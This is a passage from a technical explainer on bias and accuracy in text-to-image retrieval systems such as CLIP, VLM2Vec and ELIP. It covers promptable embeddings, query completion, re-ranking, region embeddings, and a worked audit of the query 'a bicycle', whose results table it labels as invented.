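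The table shows the effect on VLM2Vec, an embedder built on a multimodal language model. The last column is for a shortcut explained below.

| Category | Measure | No question | With question | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Recall@1 | 95.5% | 90.7% | 72.1% |
| Objects | Recall@1 | 74.4% | 75.5% | 57.1% |
| Count of people | Recall@1 | 14.4% | 72.7% | 47.5% |
| Time of day | Recall@1 | 5.5% | 18.4% | 35.7% |
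| Time of day | Recall@5 | 12.9% | 82.4% | 71.5% |
| Weather | Recall@1 | 4.3% | 14.4% | 9.0% |
| All queries | Recall@1 | 44.5% | 53.4% | 42.5% |
| All queries | Recall@5 | 58.9% | 75.5% | 67.0% |

Counting improves greatly, which shows that the model could already extract the number of people. Weather remains difficult. For time of day, the right photograph usually ranks in the top five but seldom first, which matters if a program uses only the top result.

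*Generative Embedding Benchmark* (2026) provides similar evidence by measuring how well questions about a picture can be answered from its embedding. Alibaba's largest Qwen3-VL embedder scored 33.2 when it embedded the picture alone and 65.6 when it embedded the picture and question together. A smaller model with access to the picture itself scored 84.3, so even the better embedding loses a good deal of information.

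Embedding a language model's written answer to the question worked less well. Average Recall@1 on COCO-Facet was 40.5%, lower than VLM2Vec's without any question. In one case the language model reported birds in a picture that showed only feathers in a container.

### The cost of embedding the collection again

The drawback is that a new question changes every picture's embedding. If F is the cost of running the model once and N the number of pictures, a query that needs a new question costs

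N × F + F

while CLIP only has to embed the query text. At an assumed 0.05 seconds per picture, a catalogue of eight million would take more than four and a half days.

Li and colleagues tested two ways around this. In one, an operator chooses likely questions in advance and stores a set of embeddings for each, and GPT-4o then picks the question that suits the query. This gave a Recall@1 of 52.8%, almost as good as always using the right question, although GPT-4o picked the intended question for only 8.9% of queries about gestures. The drawback is that each added question requires more storage. VLM2Vec's embeddings have 3,072 numbers, so at four bytes per number, eight questions for eight million pictures would take up about 790 gigabytes.

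The other shortcut handles questions that nobody foresaw. It samples 100 pictures and embeds each one with the question (b) as well as without it (a). From these pairs it computes a matrix W that approximately turns a into b. Since (Wa) · q = a · (Wᵀq), the system can apply the matrix to the query q and leave the stored pictures alone. Written out, the new query is

Wᵀq = Σᵢ (bᵢ · q) aᵢ

This is a weighted sum of the 100 sampled pictures, in which a picture gets more weight if the answer to the question for that picture fits the query. It takes about five seconds at the same assumed speed.

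The formula also suggests why the shortcut is unreliable. If the night pictures in the sample mostly show streets, the new query for "night" will also contain some "street", which adds a scene bias. Recall@1 for animals fell by 23 points, and overall Recall@1 was lower than with no question.

*CLAY* (2026) adapts similarity to a chosen attribute using existing CLIP and SigLIP embeddings. On a test of single-attribute searches, it raised a small CLIP model's Recall@1 from 17.8% to 24.4%. It may fail for small objects because the image encoder may not have captured them properly.

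All these methods address cases where the retrieval results don't reflect part of the query. They do little about a preference for something that isn't in the query, because nobody would know which question to ask.

### Adding words to get better-looking pictures

Short queries such as "a bird" leave most of the choice to the model. Lu, Jenni and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Words*, use that freedom to steer the search towards attractive pictures. Their method, quality-conditioned query completion, prepares a small language model for one particular collection:

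1. A captioning model describes every picture, unless the collection already has captions.
2. One program scores how attractive each picture is, and a CLIP-type model scores how well it matches its description.
3. The method divides each set of scores into low, medium and high.
4. The language model learns to write descriptions typical of each combination of levels.

When someone types "a bird" and asks for high quality, the language model extends the query to "a bird flying across some water at the beach". The search engine then searches its existing index with the longer query.

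Lu and colleagues tested this with the names of 80 everyday objects on 2.4 million Flickr pictures:

| Method | Attractiveness | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Short query | 4.74 | 0.350 |
| Short query, most attractive of the first ten | 5.31 | 0.341 |
| Completed by GPT-4o | 5.06 | 0.361 |
| Completed for high quality | 5.27 | 0.390 |

The usual alternative, in the second row, finds equally attractive pictures but loses some relevance. The completed queries appear to improve both attractiveness and relevance. But the match is a CLIP-type similarity score, not a human judgement, so it doesn't show that people who typed the short query would find the pictures more relevant.

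The added words favor some settings over others. In the published examples for high quality, a mobile phone stands in front of a waterfall, a chair is on a stage in a field, and a teddy bear sits beside an old stone house. For low quality, the teddy bear lies on a bed. None of the original queries mentioned a setting. The method has learned which settings go with high scores in the collection, and it adds them to the query. Someone looking for a picture of a phone in ordinary use would get worse results.

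The scores come from a predictor that takes CLIP's embedding of the picture as input, so biases in CLIP could also affect which pictures count as attractive. An operator who selects for beauty therefore adds the predictor's learned preferences to CLIP's.

One advantage is that people can read the completed query and delete "at the beach", whereas they cannot see a preference inside an embedding. The method requires captioning and scoring the whole collection and training the language model on the results. The training does not carry over well to another collection. A model trained on the Flickr pictures still found more attractive COCO pictures when asked to, but these matched the query hardly any better than the results of the short queries.

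### Re-ranking with the query in view

ELIP, the method that moved the photograph of cyclists on a busy street to first place, lets the query influence how the image encoder processes each candidate. It works in four steps:

1. Ordinary CLIP ranks the whole collection and passes on the first k pictures.
2. A small network turns the embedding of the query into ten extra vectors.
3. The image encoder processes each of the k pictures again, with these vectors added to its patches.
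4. The system ranks the k pictures by the similarity between their new embeddings and the query.

Only the small network needs training. Zhan and colleagues kept both encoders fixed and trained the network on two GPUs. They also grouped similar pictures and captions into the same batch, because random batches of 40 pairs would contain few hard negatives.

| Model | COCO Recall@1, before | After | Flickr30K Recall@1, before | After |
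|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 40.2% | 45.6% | 67.6% | 72.3% |
| SigLIP | 54.2% | 61.0% | 83.0% | 87.6% |
| SigLIP 2 | 56.9% | 62.9% | 83.9% | 87.7% |

For CLIP on COCO, 2.4 of the 5.4 points came from training the small network on a larger dataset with cleaner, AI-written captions. Most of the extra computation happens at search time, because each query requires k more runs of the image encoder, and k was 100 in these tests.

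The test that came closest to measuring visual bias used COCO pictures in which another object partly hides the target. ELIP raised CLIP's mean average precision only from 47.5% to 48.9%. Further training of the small network on COCO raised it to 59.9%, though some of that gain may come from familiarity with COCO's pictures. Zhan and colleagues did not measure whether ELIP reduces biases of size, position or background.

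### Why the first stage sets the limit

A re-ranker only changes the order of the pictures it receives, so

final Recall@1 = first-stage Recall@k × share of those queries in which the re-ranker puts the right picture first

CLIP's Recall@10 in this test was 75.6%. If ELIP had re-ranked only CLIP's top ten pictures, Recall@10 would have stayed the same and Recall@1 could not have exceeded 75.6%. ELIP re-ranked the top 100, and Recall@10 rose to 80.4% because some of the correct photographs moved into the top ten.

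The same limit applies to bias. In the toy calculation with 100 equally suitable photographs, a picture from the favored half came first in 94% of searches. An unbiased re-ranker would in effect pick at random among equally suitable pictures. It would still put one from the favored half first 87% of the time if it received ten candidates, and 69% if it received 50, because the first stage filled those shares of the places with pictures from that half. Only a re-ranker that received all 100 would bring the figure down to 50%.

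Re-ranking more candidates (a larger k) reduces the bias inherited from the first stage, but each extra candidate adds computation. Zhan and colleagues used up to 1,000 candidates where the first stage was less reliable.

### Several embeddings for one picture

The first stage of the search is especially likely to miss small objects. *SORCE* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test with 1,023 crowded pictures, each with a description of one inconspicuous object that usually fills less than a tenth of the frame. The paper proposes storing five embeddings per picture. A multimodal language model produces one for the whole picture and one for each quarter, and the search uses whichever is closest to the query.

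*ObjEmbed* (Fu, Su and colleagues, 2026) embeds the whole picture and up to 100 regions that a separate detector proposes. For a query about one object, a picture's score is that of its best-matching region. The table gives Recall@1 on Liu and colleagues' test and on REIRCOCO, a similar test made from COCO.

| Model | Starts from a language model | SORCE | REIRCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | No | 32.6% | 16.0% |
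| SigLIP 2 | No | 34.2% | 22.9% |
| FG-CLIP 2 | No | 46.9% | 27.3% |
| VLM2Vec-2B | Yes | 26.3% | 20.1% |
| GME-7B | Yes | 30.6% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | Yes | 49.1% | 32.6% |
| ObjEmbed-4B, best region | Yes | 71.7% | 39.3% |

ObjEmbed has a large lead on the first test. Its lead on REIRCOCO is less meaningful because the model was trained on data from that dataset. Indexing 100 regions per picture also takes about 100 times as many vectors as indexing whole pictures, or about 800 million for a catalogue of eight million pictures. On ordinary COCO captions, scored using the embedding of the whole picture, ObjEmbed's Recall@1 was 52.2%, below SigLIP 2's 55.8%.

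Scoring a picture by its best-matching region may favour crowded pictures, the opposite of CLIP's preference for simple ones, because a crowded picture has more distinct regions that could match the query by accident. Fu and colleagues did not test for this.

### Are embedders built on language models less biased?

No controlled comparison appears to answer this question for object, position or scene bias. Answering it would require training both kinds of model on the same pictures and captions, at similar size and resolution, and then varying one visual feature at a time. The large studies cover only one kind of model. Sarridis and colleagues' 194 models include no embedder built on a language model, and Wu and Albreiki tested position bias only in CLIP and related models.

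The available comparisons give mixed results. In the table above, two of the three ordinary embedders built on language models did worse than CLIP on the first test, while Qwen3-VL-Embedding did much better. FG-CLIP 2, a dual encoder trained to match regions with phrases, came close to Qwen3-VL-Embedding. The training data and task therefore seem to matter at least as much as the starting point. On COCO-Facet, all five embedders built on language models beat the CLIP-type models on average, with a Recall@1 of 43% to 49%. But one, LLaVE-2B, found the right time of day for 3.0% of queries, compared with 4.5% for CLIP.

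Li and colleagues compared refinements of the contrastive loss in a controlled study. They list several things that dual encoders handle poorly, including relations between objects, long descriptions and fine visual detail. A model that handles these better could still rank images of bicycles on streets above images of bicycles elsewhere.

Starting from a language model may also bring a bias towards text. Feng, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Giants, Retrieval Weaklings*, took embeddings directly from multimodal language models that had no retrieval training and broke them down into recognisable concepts. Most of these responded mainly to text, whereas those in CLIP and SigLIP 2 were more evenly divided. In searches that combined a picture with text, leaving the picture's tokens out of the final average barely changed the results. With one Qwen model, removing the components that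 contributed most to the similarity scores raised Recall@1 for finding COCO captions from 4.7% to 17.0%. Contrastive training may correct much of this bias, so the results can't be applied to finished embedders such as Gemini Embedding 2.

### Finding out which features to test

An operator can check a particular system without waiting for such a comparison. A useful first step is to look for features that are more common among the top results than in the pool. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, automate this. One model captions every picture in the pool, another extracts the things that the captions mention, and the method computes for each of them

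Δ = share of the top k results with the feature − share of the pool with the feature

It then resamples the data 1,000 times and reports the differences that are reliably above or below zero. For the query "person" in a set of portraits, the share of Asian women was 18.7 percentage points higher in the AIMv2 encoder's results than in the pool, and the share of smiling people was 12.3 points higher. When Parent and colleagues repeated the search on other portraits, 14 of 15 differences found across several encoders had the same direction as before.

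The captions don't need to be perfect. If the captioning model mentions a feature in 80% of the pictures that have it and 10% of those that don't, a true difference of 20 points between the top results and the rest of the pool appears as (0.8 − 0.1) × 20 = 14 points, which is too small but in the right direction. This holds only if the error rates are the same in both groups. If the model detects smiles more reliably in close-ups, and the search engine ranks close-ups higher, smiling will seem to affect the ranking even if it does not.

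A difference in frequency also can't show which feature caused it. If most street pictures in a pool are bright, a preference for streets looks the same as a preference for brightness.

### A worked audit of "a bicycle"

To separate such features, the operator has to change them one at a time. An audit of the query "a bicycle" could go as follows:

1. Fix the wording of the query, the version of the model, and a pool of 999 other pictures. Use exact search, so that an approximate index doesn't add errors.
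2. Take a photograph of a bicycle and make several versions, each with one change.
3. Make a control version in which the editing software redraws the original background. Any change in its score comes from the editing.
4. Ask people who don't know the scores whether each version is still a good picture for the query.
5. Add one version at a time to the pool, record its score and rank, and remove it again.

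Here are invented results for a daylight photograph in which the bicycle stands in the middle of a street and fills 30% of the frame.

| Version | Score | Rank | Places gained or lost against the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.272 | 6 | |
| Control, same street redrawn | 0.270 | 7 | |
| Stronger JPEG compression | 0.269 | 8 | −1 |
| Bicycle near the edge, same size | 0.266 | 11 | −4 |
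| Same street at night | 0.264 | 13 | −6 |
| Living room instead of street | 0.257 | 27 | −20 |
| Bicycle fills 5% of the frame | 0.248 | 58 | −51 |
| Shop sign reading "BICYCLES" added | 0.281 | 2 | +5 |

The operator should record both score and rank, because the effect of a score change on rank depends on how many other images in the pool have similar scores. The living-room version scores 0.009 less than the version with the bicycle near the edge and ranks 16 places lower. The version with the small bicycle scores another 0.009 less but ranks a further 31 places lower.

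Each change has to keep everything else the same. Liu and colleagues' test includes enlarged versions of its pictures, which are useful for studying size, but enlarging a picture also crops out part of the background. Pasting the same bicycle into the scene at a smaller scale avoids this. If the bicycle is moved to test position, it has to stay within the central square that CLIP's preprocessing keeps.

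Which of these effects count as bias depends on the ratings from the fourth step. If people consider the living-room picture just as suitable, its drop of 20 places is a scene bias. If they find the small bicycle hard to see, much of that picture's drop is justified.

One photograph is weak evidence, so the operator should repeat the test with perhaps 20. If the living room lowers the rank in 17 of them, chance is an unlikely explanation, since a split at least that uneven would occur only about 0.3% of the time if the background made no difference. It is also worth testing features with large effects in combination. If moving to the edge lowers the score of a large bicycle by 0.004 but that of a small one by 0.012, testing each feature separately will underestimate the loss for small objects at the edge.

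A second query, "a bicycle in a living room", tests whether the model can use the setting when the query names it. The living-room version should rank above the street version. If it doesn't, subtracting the background from the embeddings would make the problem worse, and a promptable embedding with a prompt about the setting is a better candidate.

Testing a proposed remedy on the same versions shows whether it would help. A re-ranker that receives the first 50 results could move the living-room version from 27th place to the top, but it would never process the version with the small bicycle, which is in 58th place. To improve that version's rank, the operator would need to pass more results to the re-ranker, embed image regions separately, or use a different encoder.
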